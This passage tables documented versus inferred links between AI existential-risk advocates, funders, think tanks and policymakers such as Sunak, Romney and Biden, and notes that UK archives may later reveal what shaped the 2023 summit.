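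### Documented and inferred links

| Link | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads and Sunak | They discussed existential threats, and he later cited AI builders' warnings | The meeting changed his mind |
| Hogarth's article and his appointment | The article came out two months before the appointment | The article got him the job |
| Bengio, Christiano and the taskforce | Both sat on its advisory board | Their advice shaped the summit |
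| Open Philanthropy and the fellows | It funded their salaries | The fellows changed legislation |
| Alstott and Romney | Romney said the testimony underscored his fear | The testimony created that fear |
| RAND and Biden's order | RAND received grants for AI research | RAND determined what was in the order |
| PauseAI and Mohamed | He thanked its members for their help | They supplied particular arguments |
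| AI companies and extinction risk | Company heads signed the statement and lobbied on regulation | They warned of extinction to avoid regulation |

The arguments reached policymakers through several documented routes, including company heads, scientists, paid specialists and campaigners, but there is rarely evidence that any one route was necessary. Some of the missing evidence for Britain may become public, because the government normally transfers its records to the National Archives after 20 years. Papers from 2023 could then show what Sunak and his advisers read before they decided to hold the summit.
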